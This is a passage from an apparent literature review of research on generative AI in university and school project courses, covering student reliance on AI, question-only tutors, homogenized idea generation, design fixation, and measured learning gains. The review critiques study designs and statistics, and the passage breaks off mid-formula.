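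| Milestone | Average reliance on AI | Average grade, high-reliance groups | Average grade, low-reliance groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and design | 26.7% | 75.7 | 70.2 |
| Implementation | 40.9% | 88.1 | 84.3 |
| Testing | 47% | 79.6 | 81.2 |

None of the differences in grades was statistically significant. Wang and colleagues conclude that allowing AI in courses like theirs does not hinder learning, but their evidence is too weak to support this. Eighteen groups are too few to detect a moderate effect, and the groups that relied more on AI may have differed in other ways. More importantly, the AI had helped make the graded work, so the grades do not show what the students learned.

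The students' reports describe AI both helping them with their work and doing it for them, sometimes in the same group. One group noticed that it had forgotten about push notifications while using AI to help reword its requirements. The same group wrote that getting solutions immediately "blocks the thinking process", and that it sometimes accepted wrong ones. Another group, which did not understand how Android handles location, used AI-suggested code that failed to update the user's position, and finished the milestone late. Complaints from early 2025 about the quality of AI code are probably outdated, but better code would make it even easier for students to let AI do the work.

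Students who do not know how to begin a project may be the most likely to let a language model do the work for them. *Relying on LLMs* (2026) examined conversations between chatbots and five students working on projects. Most adapted the chatbots' suggestions and tried them out. The one who copied the model's plan did so because they had no idea how to begin. A larger survey, cited in *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026), found that 54 per cent of college students in science and engineering use AI to support their own reasoning and 46 per cent use it as a shortcut to answers.

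### Guidance tools in project courses

Dai, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *How Generative AI Enables an Online Project-Based Learning Platform*, followed education students in Macau over two semesters. In weekly three-hour sessions, 21 groups worked on a platform with a built-in chatbot. The chatbot had ready-made functions for brainstorming, information search, translation, scenario design and role play. The researchers recorded the students' screens and coded the students' actions.

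By the second semester, students checked the accuracy of the chatbot's answers 95.65 per cent less often. They also came up with a concept or plan 65.79 per cent less often and reread the project requirements 67.61 per cent less often. Dai and colleagues attribute this partly to growing confidence and partly to possible over-reliance, but conclude that the tool's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

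The pattern is consistent with substitution, but the study is weak evidence for it. Every group had the chatbot, so the study cannot show whether students would have checked and planned less in a second semester without it. The groups also did a new task each week, and the later tasks may have called for less planning. The counts were probably small, since the reported fall of 95.65 per cent matches a drop from 23 instances to one. The paper's figures also conflict, since 21 groups of five or six would make at least 105 students, but the acknowledgements thank 60. Hailiang Technology Group, an education company, funded the study, and the first author has a post there.

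The positive findings have the same weakness. Groups with higher grades asked the chatbot more precise questions and kept up longer exchanges, but strong students might do this with any source of help. Students also saved two to three hours of study a week, but this helps them only if they still did the thinking themselves.

*Effects of a ChatGPT-based flipped learning guiding approach* (Li, 2023) compared two classes of chemistry students training as teachers in China, who made small animated teaching materials in PowerPoint. One class of 42 used a chat group with an "AI teacher" built on ChatGPT, which sent them a task each day, answered questions at any time and reminded them that its answers could be wrong. The other class, of 39, had the same human teacher and an ordinary chat group. After three weeks, two instructors scored each student's project out of 100.

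Li reports average scores, adjusted for the students' earlier projects, of 89.93 with the AI teacher and 87.13 without it. The first figure is almost certainly a misprint for 88.93. This kind of adjustment should raise one class's total by as much as it lowers the other's. It lowered the average of the 39 students by 0.14 points, a total of 5.46, so it should have raised the average of the other 42 by 0.13, from 88.80 to 88.93. Li's test statistic, *F* = 8.32, points the same way. Dividing the square of the gap by the sum of the squared standard errors should give roughly that number:

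1.80² ÷ (0.43² + 0.45²) = 8.4

2.80² ÷ (0.43² + 0.45²) = 20.2

The real gap is therefore about 1.8 points out of 100, which is still roughly 0.6 standard deviations because the scores were close together.

Students with the AI teacher also rated their confidence, motivation and creative thinking higher, but these were self-reports, and the study had only one class in each group. The AI teacher had no rule against doing the students' work, and one student praised it for providing "good solutions", so the better projects may be partly the AI's work.

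Li attributes much of the benefit to instant answers, and a student in the other class complained about long waits. Murtazin, Shvets and colleagues (2025), in *Student support during project-based learning using simulated automated formative feedback*, tested quick answers without a language model. At Tallinn University of Technology, 86 students worked on four-week software projects, mostly in pairs. Each week, teachers imitated an automated system by answering one group almost immediately, using some prepared responses. The others got feedback at the end of the week and replies to emails within one to three days.

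Students rated the two arrangements about equally on most questions, though they found the quick answers slightly more useful (4.41 out of 5 against 4.23). This suggests that speed alone does not change students' opinions much, but only 43 completed questionnaires covered the quick answers. The researchers did not compare the quality of the projects, so the study cannot show whether speed improves students' work.

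### More and less explicit hints

These project studies compared having a tool with not having it, or quick help with slow help. None varied how much the help gave away. Mihaylova, Logacheva and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance*, did this with short exercises in an online web-development course, not with projects. When a student submitted code with errors, the system showed the usual test results and, in some cases, one of three kinds of hint from GPT-4o:

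- General feedback listed up to three problems, with an explanation and a fix for each.
- Single-issue feedback gave one problem and one fix.
- Diagnostic feedback listed up to three problems and no fixes.

The system chose the kind of hint at random for each student and exercise, so the same student could get different kinds on different exercises. The analysis covers 3,153 student-exercise pairs, all of which ended in a correct solution within 30 minutes.

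With single-issue feedback, students needed about 19 per cent less time than with test results alone (*b* = −0.214 on the logarithm of time, which corresponds to a change of *e*ᵇ − 1). Diagnostic feedback reduced the time by about 18 per cent and general feedback by about 11 per cent. Diagnostic feedback reduced the number of attempts the most, by about 18 per cent.

Students were therefore no slower when the model told them what was wrong and left them to fix it. But withholding the fix cannot fully explain the faster times, because single-issue feedback included a fix and was at least as fast. Both faster formats gave students less to read than general feedback, which fits Shute's finding that long comments tend to go unread. The best format may also depend on experience, since single-issue feedback cut attempts by about 20 per cent for experienced programmers but only about 4 per cent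 for novices.

Diagnostic hints still do part of the student's work, because they locate the error. In a course that teaches debugging, this would be what Ul Haq calls attentional substitution. Finishing an exercise sooner also does not show that a student has learned more from it, and Mihaylova and colleagues did not measure later learning.

### When students turn to another tool

Students can get around a model that won't do their work by using one that will. In *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026), a physics instructor describes building a tutor for a class of about 15 that would discuss problems without giving answers. It was excellent for students willing to engage but useless for those who wanted the answer, because an unrestricted model was "two browser tabs away". *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (2026) cites earlier research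 in which students resisted restrictive tools even when they recognised the benefits.

The best test is a randomised trial in *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (Eastwood, Denny and colleagues, 2026) with 132 students in an introductory programming course. The students solved three short problems with one of four tutors. Two tutors replied only with questions, and two gave brief explanations without complete solutions. One tutor of each type had access to the problem and the student's code, while the other had access only to the conversation.

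Students gave the question-only tutor that could see their code the lowest rating for helping them finish, 3.53 out of 5, against 4.12 to 4.27 for the others. In that group, seven of 30 students (23 per cent) also used another chatbot, compared with 9 to 15 per cent in the other groups. The difference in ratings was statistically significant, but the difference in chatbot use was not. The trial probably undercounts students who turned to other chatbots, because the researchers excluded anyone who never used their assigned tutor, including those who went straight to another chatbot.

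Limits alone do not explain the low rating, since students rated the question-only tutor that could not see their code at 4.12. They had to send it about 11 messages per problem, roughly twice as many as the other groups. Perhaps students mind questions more when the tutor can see their mistake. That would matter for Ul Haq's design, which also reads the group's work and replies mostly with questions.

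One reply to the objection is that students can dislike a tutor and still learn more from it. Pisan cites a randomised study in which students who practised with an unrestricted chatbot later did worse without it, while those whose version guided them with questions did not. Eastwood and colleagues also distinguish liking from learning, but found no sign that students learned more from a tutor they liked less. When they asked students to find and explain one of the bugs again, the group with the lowest-rated tutor had the smallest share of full explanations, though this difference was not significant either.

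Some students welcome questions. Nahar (2025), in *Exploring student perspectives on AI-generated feedback using a Socratic method chatbot*, held a focus group with 14 final-year business students after a chatbot had asked them questions about their coursework drafts. They found the questions useful and said they engaged more deeply with their work, but still preferred feedback from a tutor.

Evidence also suggests that students avoid guidance whether or not a tool has limits. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) analysed 500 conversations and found almost the same rate of resistance on restricted platforms (0.227) as on an unrestricted one (0.223). Resistance most often meant ignoring the guidance. But the conversations cannot show how many students had left the restricted platforms for something else.

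If teachers cannot keep students inside a restricted tool, they can teach them to write better requests so that they use any model more productively, as *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* describes. The physics instructor chose to assess students through a one-to-one conversation about their work, which makes it hard for them to pass off a model's thinking as their own. Many project courses already end with a presentation and defence that could serve this purpose. But the kettle team's defence comes in week four, two weeks after the team should have practised working out its own requirements.

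## Idea generation and divergent thinking

When a team asks a model for ideas, substitution is hard to avoid, because coming up with ideas is often the point of the activity. In week three, the kettle team has to sketch several designs before it builds one. If the team asks a model for twenty ways to make a full kettle feel lighter, it will get them in seconds, and most will be sensible. Whether this helps depends on the teacher's goal, which could be a better kettle, a variety of kettles across the class, or students who can think of designs themselves.

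In psychology, divergent thinking means producing many, varied and unusual ideas in answer to an open question. In the most common test, people list unusual uses for an everyday object, such as using a pair of pants as a flag (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024, *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*).

### How researchers score ideas

Al-khresheh, Demirkol Orak and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling Divergent Thinking as a Mediator*, list the four usual measures as fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration.

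| Measure | What it describes | How researchers usually score it |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | How many ideas a person has | Count them, leaving out unclear ones |
| Flexibility | How many kinds of idea there are | Sort the ideas into categories and count the categories |
| Originality | How unusual the ideas are | Have judges rate each idea, or count the ideas that few others had |
| Elaboration | How detailed the ideas are | Count the words or details added to the basic idea |

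Suppose the kettle team writes down "thinner walls", "a lighter lid", "a smaller tank" and "a stand that tips the kettle". Its fluency is four, but its flexibility is only two because the first three ideas all reduce the weight.

Fluency, the number of ideas produced, means little when a model is involved because a model can keep listing ideas for as long as anyone asks. *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative* therefore compared people with ChatGPT on equal numbers of ideas. Originality takes the most work to score because somebody has to judge every idea. Kumar and colleagues had more than 9,000 ideas to score, so they used a model that other researchers had trained on people's ratings from 1 to 5. Its scores correlated at 0.81 with human ratings.

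### One team's ideas and a whole class's

These scores describe the ideas of one person or team and don't show whether other teams had the same ideas. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), a study of student essays, treats an essay's similarity to every other student's essay as a separate question from its quality, and argues that a good quality score does not predict how similar the essay is.

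Pooled diversity is how much the ideas of a whole class differ from one another. Researchers often measure it by turning each idea into an embedding, as in the search for relevant course documents, and calculating the cosine similarity of every pair:

pooled diversity = 1 − average similarity of all pairs of ideas

In this invented example, four teams redesign a kettle without a language model, and four teams in an otherwise identical class do the same task with one. A judge rates each design out of 10.

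| Team | Design without a model | Rating | Design with a model | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tipping stand | 5 | Tipping stand | 7 |
| B | Tap at the base | 6 | Tap at the base | 8 |
| C | Second handle | 5 | Tipping stand | 7 |
| D | One-cup kettle | 7 | Tap at the base | 8 |

Every team does better with the model, and the average rating rises from 5.75 to 7.5, but the class now has two concepts instead of four. For simplicity, two designs have a similarity of 1 if they share a concept and 0 if they don't. Without the model, none of the six pairs of teams match, so pooled diversity is 1. With it, two pairs match (A with C, and B with D), so pooled diversity is 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67.

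No single team has a reason to mind, but the class has fewer designs to compare at the final presentations, and if the tipping stand turns out to be too tall for most kitchens, half the class has the same problem. The ratings also don't show whether team C could still come up with something like the second handle on its next project. Finding out would require a later test without the model.

### Better ideas that are more alike

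Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, ran an online experiment in which people wrote short stories, and some could get story ideas from a language model. Evaluators rated the stories written with the model's ideas as more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers benefited most. But these stories were more similar to one another than the stories people wrote alone. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains but the group produces a narrower range of stories.

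Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025), in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, reanalysed data from Lee and Chung, who had randomly assigned people to creative tasks with or without ChatGPT. Each person submitted one idea. Judges preferred the ideas from ChatGPT users, but when Meincke and colleagues compared the ideas with one another, they found that those ideas were less varied. In one task, people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. According to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, a summary from the researchers' own institute, 94 per cent of the ideas from ChatGPT users shared overlapping concepts. The trade publication HR Dive reports that nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Every idea from the people without ChatGPT was unique.

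Compared with people who invent a toy in a few minutes, students who spend weeks on a design project and see their classmates' sketches along the way have more chances to move away from an idea that everyone else has had.

The most detailed evidence on product ideas comes from Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*. In 2021, before chatbots were common, 50 business students on a product design course at a US university had to think of physical products for college students that could sell for $50 or less. The researchers picked 200 of these ideas at random. They then had GPT-4 write 100 ideas from the students' instructions, and another 100 after giving it six successful ideas from earlier courses. College-age people recruited online rated how likely they were to buy each product and, in a separate survey, how novel it was.

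| | Students | GPT-4, same instructions | GPT-4, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood of buying | 40.4% | 46.4% | 49.3% |
| Ideas among the best 40 of all 400 | 5 of 200 | 15 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Average novelty rating | 40.6% | 36.7% | 36.1% |
| Pooled diversity | 0.773 | 0.585 | 0.572 |

People were no more likely to want the products when GPT-4 rewrote the students' ideas in its own style, so polished wording does not explain the model's lead. Students and GPT-4 had exactly the same number of ideas that were above the median for both novelty and likelihood of buying. The students had more ideas that were novel but unpopular, which a teacher might want to discuss even though a company would discard them.

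This study compares students' ideas with a model's ideas. It doesn't compare students who have a model with students who don't, so its results predict what would happen in a class only to the extent that students hand in the model's ideas more or less unchanged.

Later models did better, though not always. GPT-4 Turbo, from April 2024, reached a diversity of 0.756, close to the students' 0.773, but the reasoning model o3-mini, from January 2025, scored only 0.495 because it kept proposing desk organisers. All the models date from February 2025 or earlier, so the size of the gap between models and students today is uncertain.

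In one of the experiments, the researchers asked for each idea in a new conversation, and the ideas were much less diverse. A class does much the same thing when each team opens its own chat and asks for a concept. Each team sees a single good answer and has no way of knowing that other teams are reading similar ones.

The same study also found ways to recover the variety:

- **Mixing models.** A pool of ideas from four companies' models scored 0.763, which was not significantly different from the students.
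- **Changing the request.** Diversity rose when each request included a different random persona, such as a nursing student who works nights, or a practical constraint, such as having to fold flat into an envelope. Adding a random Shakespeare sonnet did much less.

*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated the core of Doshi and Hauser's experiment with human writers, but drew the model's story ideas from a range of personas instead of one standard request, and the stories remained varied. A teacher could do this at no cost by giving each kettle team a different user to design for, such as someone with arthritis or a parent holding a baby.

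One large experiment found the opposite effect. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), people saw ideas from earlier participants, mixed in some conditions with ideas from ChatGPT, before adding their own. The ChatGPT ideas made the human ideas more diverse. Without them, people built on earlier ideas and the group converged on a few. The paper suggests that seeing a model's ideas as starting points may widen a group's thinking, while working actively with the model narrows it. This would fit the other results, but it remains a guess because the experiments also differ in task and setting.

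### Sticking to an example

A model's ideas can also narrow an individual designer's thinking. Design fixation means sticking to an example one has seen, usually without noticing. If the kettle team starts from a picture of an ordinary kettle, most of its sketches will probably have a spout, and the team may never think of putting a tap at the base. *FocusGen* (2026), which presents a design exploration tool, notes that fixation affects experts as well as novices.

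In an experiment by Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues, cited in both *FocusGen* and *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* (2026), designers who saw AI-generated images showed more fixation and had fewer, less varied and less original ideas than a baseline group. *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* adds that designers can transfer their fixation from the original example to the AI's images. The result may not apply fully to text, because an image specifies shape, material and proportions all at once and so may cause more fixation than a sentence.

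In *Gen-AI-tecture* (2026), a study of architecture students working with AI tools, one student said they would normally stop after two or three room layouts but had quickly tried five or six. Another said the variations they got were "quite similar to what I already had in mind". These are students' impressions, and the study did not compare their layouts with those of students working without AI.

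*Using Generative AI in Software Design Education* (2025) examined conversations between ChatGPT and student teams designing a traffic simulator. The teams asked for ideas, but there was little sign that they asked for more after the first reply, even though repeating the request would have produced different ones. A team that stops at the first reply gets the most predictable ideas, which are probably the same ones other teams get.

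### Ideas in student projects

Most research on real student projects relies on interviews. *Designing Child-Centric AI Learning Environments* (Zha, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) is an early example, now mainly of historical interest. Twelve Chinese students aged 14 to 16 first spent a week on ideas for a low-carbon campus, and some became so absorbed in the chatbots that they stopped talking to their groups. In the main programme, 31 students in seven groups worked on the same theme for 48 hours over a week. Each group had a mentor and one shared laptop, and had to find a problem, think of at least 15 solutions, choose among them and build a prototype.

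One group of students had planned to weigh leftover food in the canteen. After ChatGPT mentioned refrigeration, they moved on to packing leftovers for people to take away, a service few Chinese school canteens offer. Other students disliked the help. One preferred "a blank canvas" to templates that might limit his ideas, and another found the chatbot's answers rather narrow.

Zha and colleagues conclude that the models improved every stage of the project, but their design can't support this because every group had the models and nobody scored the ideas. The study is more useful as a record of how students felt and of a practical problem. Each group had one laptop, and in one group a single confident student did all the prompting.

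In *Exploring ChatGPT's Impact on Student-Team Ideation Outcomes for New Product Development*, Bunn, Wright and colleagues (2024) scored the ideas that students produced. They ran the same one-day workshop for two classes at Brigham Young University in the US. Sixteen students in four teams worked with pens and sticky notes, and 19 students in four teams also had ChatGPT (version 3.5) on a screen. Each team had two eight-minute sessions, and two instructors sorted and counted the ideas. The paper gives results per student, but the teams with ChatGPT were larger on average, so the lower half of this table converts the results to per-team figures.

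| | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas per student (fluency) | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| Categories per student (flexibility) | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Original ideas per student | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Ideas per team | 22.4 | 24.2 |
| Categories per team | 11.2 | 12.4 |
| Original ideas per team | 3.2 | 1.9 |

Bunn and colleagues report that the class with ChatGPT did slightly worse on fluency and flexibility per student, but it did slightly better per team. Neither measure is clearly right, because a fifth team member adds some ideas but few new categories. Only the difference in originality holds on both measures, and it amounts to about 13 original ideas against 8 in the whole experiment. Because the experiment had only one class in each condition, this is weak evidence at most.

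Students asked ChatGPT for facts, such as whether zippers can be waterproof, in 22 of their 60 messages, and for comparable ideas, such as unusual ways to store food on the go, in 20. They asked it to solve the design problem in only three. The experiment therefore mainly tested ChatGPT as a source of facts and comparable ideas rather than finished concepts. The teams with ChatGPT also talked more, which may have left them less time to write ideas down.

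The project students in *Relying on LLMs* used models more confidently, and mostly adapted chatbots' suggestions instead of copying them. One asked how to improve an online platform, then searched for open-source projects that did something similar. Another adapted the improvements a model suggested for a circuit. None of the six instructors mentioned this use until the researchers described it, but all six then approved of asking a model for directions and inspiration. Five thought the model should give ideas directly, then ask questions about what the student had overlooked.

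That is much more permissive than Ul Haq's brainstorming rules, which don't allow the model to add ideas. One of the six instructors was closer to Ul Haq's view, objecting that if students have no ideas and the model plans their experiment, the model has done the work the project is meant to teach.

### Having ideas later without the model

Kumar and colleagues ran the clearest test of how well people generate ideas after using a language model. They randomly assigned 460 adults, recruited online, to three groups. Participants had two minutes to think of creative uses for each of three objects, such as a tire or a shoe. One group worked alone. The second saw seven ideas from GPT-4o for each object. The third saw seven strategies, based on a well-known checklist for changing existing things, but no ideas. Everyone then played the video game *Snake* for a minute and thought of uses for a new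 object without help.

Neither strategies nor ready-made ideas made people's ideas more original while the help was available. GPT-4o's ideas averaged 3.25 out of 5, nearly half a point more than the ideas of the people who saw them, so these people evidently did not just copy the best ones. In the final round, the people who had seen strategies had less original ideas than those who had always worked alone (*p* = 0.009), and their ideas were more alike, both for each person and across the group. The people who had seen ready-made ideas did not differ significantly from those who had worked alone.

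This result gives some reason to doubt that hints are safer than answers, but it does not show that strategies are worse than ideas, because the strategies and ideas groups did not differ significantly. The strategies were also a fixed list that people had to read under time pressure, not a reply to something they had written. The whole experiment took about 12 minutes, so it can show that a few minutes of help did not teach people to be more original, but not what a term of such help would do.

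In a second experiment, 640 people had to find the word that links three others, as "book" links "shelf", "log" and "worm". This tests convergent thinking, or narrowing the possibilities to one answer. In the unaided rounds, people who had earlier received hints from the model scored 10.6 percentage points lower than people who had received no help. The scores of people who had seen the answers did not differ significantly from those of people who had received no help.

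Not every study finds an effect. Ul Haq cites Medeiros and colleagues (2025), who tested whether material labelled as coming from a person or from ChatGPT changed people's scores on a test of how unrelated their word associations were. They found mostly no detectable difference. This is a reason not to assume that any contact with a model's output dulls people's thinking, but finding unrelated words is very different from designing a product. Ul Haq also notes that the study did not look at groups learning a creative technique.

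### Whether students should list their own ideas first

Many beginners get stuck at a blank page, which is the argument for letting students use a model from the start. *Toward sustainable aesthetic education* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research suggesting that AI tools help by giving novices something to start from. Even a dull suggestion can help. In *SuperSkillsStack* (2026), a study of a design course, one group called the AI's suggestions generic but said they gave it something to agree or disagree with. Doshi and Hauser's finding that less creative writers gained most is consistent with these results.

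Liu and colleagues also ran a randomised trial with 63 art and design students in a two-week landscape-sketching workshop. The students with AI tools improved more on a questionnaire about their disposition to think critically (*d* = 0.70). The trial does not settle when students should use AI, because those with the tools could use them throughout, and it did not measure the number or variety of students' ideas.

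One reason for teams to list their own ideas before asking a model for more is that, once they have seen the model's list, they can no longer find out what they would have thought of alone. Listing ideas first also gives students practice in generating them, which is the purpose of the activity. And it should make the ideas more varied across teams, since the teams would have different starting points.

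None of the experiments in this section randomly varied the order, so the evidence on its effect is indirect. The most useful evidence comes from Terwiesch and colleagues, who gave GPT-4o 100 of the students' ideas, had it propose ten different solutions to the problem behind each one, and picked one of the ten at random. This was particularly effective at making the pool of ideas more diverse, which suggests that when people choose the problems, a model can suggest solutions without making everyone's ideas similar. For the kettle team, this means doing its user research before asking the model for designs.

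Other support is weaker. *From Individual Prompts to Collective Intelligence* (2026), which describes group activities for 140 engineering students, concludes that the timing of AI use significantly affects learning, but it relies on surveys and classroom observation. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine, Meincke advises teams to start with human ideas. One of Zha and colleagues' groups did so by accident. It had run out of ideas about canteen waste when its mentor turned to the chatbots, which suggested food packaging and charity fridges.

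On balance, most students are better off starting with a short list of their own ideas, since this takes ten minutes and rules nothing out. It probably works best if each member writes alone before the group talks. Ul Haq notes that people in group brainstorming can delay one another's contributions, and that hearing others' ideas can narrow the range of ideas as well as stimulate new ones. A student who is still stuck after ten minutes could ask the model for facts before asking it for a concept.

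Students might not come up with their own ideas before using a model unless a teacher asks them to. Members of one group in Zha and colleagues' programme wanted to exhaust their own ideas first, but feared that groups using a model would get ahead. A teacher can remove that pressure by having every team hand in its own list of ideas before anyone opens a chatbot.

To test the effect of order directly, an experiment could randomly assign teams to use the model either before or after listing their own ideas. Judges who don't know each team's order would rate the designs. The researchers would measure how much the designs differ across teams and, some weeks later, ask each student to come up with ideas for a new problem without the model.

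## Learning gains measured in project courses

Researchers studying project courses usually grade the finished project or ask students how much they have learned. Few test students weeks later on a new problem without the model.

Students' ratings of their own skill and their project grades can both rise when the students have learned nothing. In a team designing a kettle, for example, a model may have drawn the picture that makes the students feel skilled, or suggested the smaller tank that earns the grade. A test measures learning better, but only if students take it without the model and it covers work that both groups being compared have practised.

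### The product-design study

The fullest recent comparison comes from the Chinese product-design course, which ran in autumn 2025. Chen, Zhao and colleagues compared two existing classes of 30 students, who spent four weeks redesigning a product with the same milestones, class time and formal critiques. One class used AI at every stage:

1. **Analysing the old product.** Students took it apart, uploaded photographs to ChatGPT (running GPT-5) and asked for an analysis of its form, materials and function. They then made ChatGPT justify its assumptions and checked them against the object.
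2. **Research.** ChatGPT helped them identify users and their problems, compare rival products and summarise safety standards.
3. **Design.** ChatGPT suggested improvements and helped write descriptions, which an image generator turned into pictures. Another program turned the chosen concepts into rough 3D models for the students to correct.
4. **Presentation.** Kimi, a Chinese language model, helped organise the talk, and ChatGPT played a critical reviewer while students rehearsed their defence.

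The other class measured by hand, searched the web, brainstormed, sketched and built 3D models without AI, and got feedback from the instructor and classmates.

At the start and end of the project, students rated themselves from 1 to 7 on 18 statements, three for each of six outcomes. The last column of the table gives the probability of a difference in gains at least as large as the one observed if AI had no effect.

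| Outcome, as students rated it | Gain without AI | Gain with AI | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of design | 0.51 | 1.09 | 0.043 |
| Problem-solving and creativity | 0.45 | 1.56 | 0.002 |
| Basic use of tools | 0.17 | 1.21 | 0.009 |
| Advanced design application | 0.22 | 1.74 | < 0.001 |
| Engagement and participation | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.662 |
| Ethical and user-centred responsibility | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.762 |

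Four of the six gains were significantly larger with AI at the usual threshold of 0.05. However, running six tests raises the chance of a false positive. A common correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 ÷ 6 = 0.0083. Only the gains in problem-solving and creativity, and in advanced design application, are significant at that stricter threshold.

They are also the two outcomes on which the AI class had started furthest behind. By the end it was ahead by 0.70 points on the first and 0.88 on the second, so part of its larger gain was catching up. For advanced design application, Chen, Zhao and colleagues adjusted the final ratings for the starting ones, and the gap remained significant. But the adjustment could not change much, because a student's first rating barely predicted the last one (*p* = 0.17). That is odd, since the same students answered the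 same questions four weeks apart. Perhaps the project changed what students meant by advanced design, in which case the two ratings are not on the same scale.

Engagement and ethical responsibility rose by similar amounts in both classes. Chen, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the project itself may have produced these gains. They also note that both ratings started fairly high, which left less room to improve. With 30 students in each class, the results are compatible with a true difference of about half a point in either direction. The study found no sign that students who had ChatGPT describe a product's likely users felt less responsible towards real ones, but it could easily have missed a modest effect.

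#### The grades

The class with AI and the class without it had almost the same average midterm marks, at 78.0 and 77.6 out of 100. Their final marks were 87.0 and 78.0. This nine-point gap is about 1.3 standard deviations, roughly three times the average effect in the controlled feedback studies that Wisniewski and colleagues pooled.

The markers used a rubric covering novelty, feasibility and overall design quality. Blind marking is the study's best feature, though markers may still have recognised AI-made pictures.

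One class was already using ChatGPT during the first part of the project, when students did the design research, problem framing and early ideas marked at midterm. The equal midterm marks therefore do not establish that the classes started level, although Chen, Zhao and colleagues treat them as confirmation. If ChatGPT had helped with that work, the class using it would probably have scored lower without it, so the classes did not start level. If it had not helped, the whole benefit appeared later, once software was producing pictures and 3D models. In either case, the results do not show that the students had become better designers, since the final mark was for work they made with the tools.

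The researchers also kept no systematic record of how much each student used AI, so nobody can check whether heavier users gained more or whether students followed the instruction to treat AI output as a draft. Chen, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this, but suggest that the results are more consistent with a benefit from structured use of AI than from access alone. To separate the two, they would have needed a third class that had the same tools but no structure.

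The result is promising enough to justify repeating the study with many more classes than one on each side.

### Two weaker comparisons

In *Empowering Future Innovators*, Antony, Pradana and colleagues (2025) studied 80 pupils aged about 16 or 17 at a selective state school in Magelang, Indonesia. Two classes of 40 did a biology project on the circulatory system, and one class used AI. Afterwards, pupils took an essay test of analytical and creative thinking, and observers scored how well they collaborated.

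In a study by Antony and colleagues, the class with AI scored 5.67 points higher on analytical thinking, 4.12 higher on creative thinking and 3.89 higher on collaboration. They gave no test beforehand, so the class may already have been ahead. They report neither the classes' averages nor the maximum score, so it is hard to tell whether 5.67 points is a large difference. They credit the AI tool with visualising data, giving feedback and allocating tasks, but their method does not name the tool or describe what pupils did with it.

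The published figures also disagree with one another. When a study compares two groups, the test statistic *F* should equal the square of the gap divided by its standard error:

| Outcome | Calculation | *F* it implies | *F* in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical thinking | (5.67 ÷ 1.23)² | 21.2 | 10.45 |
| Creative thinking | (4.12 ÷ 1.45)² | 8.1 | 8.67 |
| Collaboration | (3.89 ÷ 1.34)² | 8.4 | 5.89 |

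The paper's sum of squares column also measures how far apart the two classes were. For two classes of 40, it should be 20 times the square of the gap between their average scores, or about 643 for analytical thinking. The paper gives 150.2, which would match a gap of only 2.7 points. The study can't be used as evidence of how much AI helped until someone corrects the tables.

Alabdulrahman (2026), in *Human-AI Collaborative Learning*, had 88 business students at Prince Mohammad Bin Fahd University in Saudi Arabia use ChatGPT to picture a "future technology" that applied at least three ideas from their information-systems course. The average course grade was 77.34 per cent, compared with 71.29 per cent the semester before, a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. Alabdulrahman calls this difference statistically significant because of its size, but reports no significance test.

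The two semesters had different students, and the exams may have differed in difficulty. The project also replaced or supplemented the earlier students' work, so the rise may owe more to the project than to ChatGPT. Students gave an average rating of 4.64 out of 5 for recommending the project to future classes, but this is little evidence of what they learned.

The randomised studies described earlier don't fill the gap, because every team in the Padua study received feedback, and Liu and colleagues' main result comes from a questionnaire about thinking habits. A trial with random assignment, a group without the model and a later test would be better evidence than any of these.

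### Averages across many studies

Researchers can partly make up for small studies by pooling those that ask roughly the same question. Fan, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, pooled 36 university studies that compared students who used generative AI with students who did not. The average effect was *g* = 0.50, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.37 to 0.63. Because many studies contributed several of the 132 results, their model allowed for similarity among results from the same study.

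Of the 132 results, 88 come from scales on which students rated themselves. This does not appear to have inflated the average. Self-ratings averaged 0.51, standardised tests 0.55 and experts' ratings 0.44, and the differences were not significant. The overall average combines exam scores with motivation, confidence and critical thinking, so it does not estimate how much any one of them improved.

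The evidence includes almost no project work. Fan and colleagues put "project performance" in a category for applying knowledge, which has only three results. Their average effect is 0.66, but the interval runs from −0.68 to 2.00, which includes both serious harm and a very large benefit. "Project design performance" is in a separate category for understanding and creativity, where 26 results average 0.67. A grade for a product that students designed, such as a kettle, could reasonably go in either category.

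The average effect differed significantly by teaching method (*p* = 0.038). It was 1.03 for collaborative learning but only 0.37 for inquiry learning, in which students investigate a question. A project course involves both, so the estimate for the kettle course would be nearly three times as large if a researcher classed it as collaborative learning rather than inquiry learning. The difference between methods may be due to chance, because Fan and colleagues tested seven such factors. If none of the seven mattered and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 30 per cent chance that at least one would look significant.

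#### Small studies and home-made tests

*Evaluating the effects of Generative AI on student learning outcomes* (Hu, Pang and Xing, 2025) pooled 44 results from 21 studies and found an average effect of 0.57. The average was 1.22 in studies with small samples, 0.48 in those with medium-sized samples and 0.55 in those with large samples.

One possible reason is publication bias, the tendency for journals to publish significant results more often than others. With *n* students in each group, an effect is significant only if it is larger than roughly

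2 × √(2 ÷ *n*)

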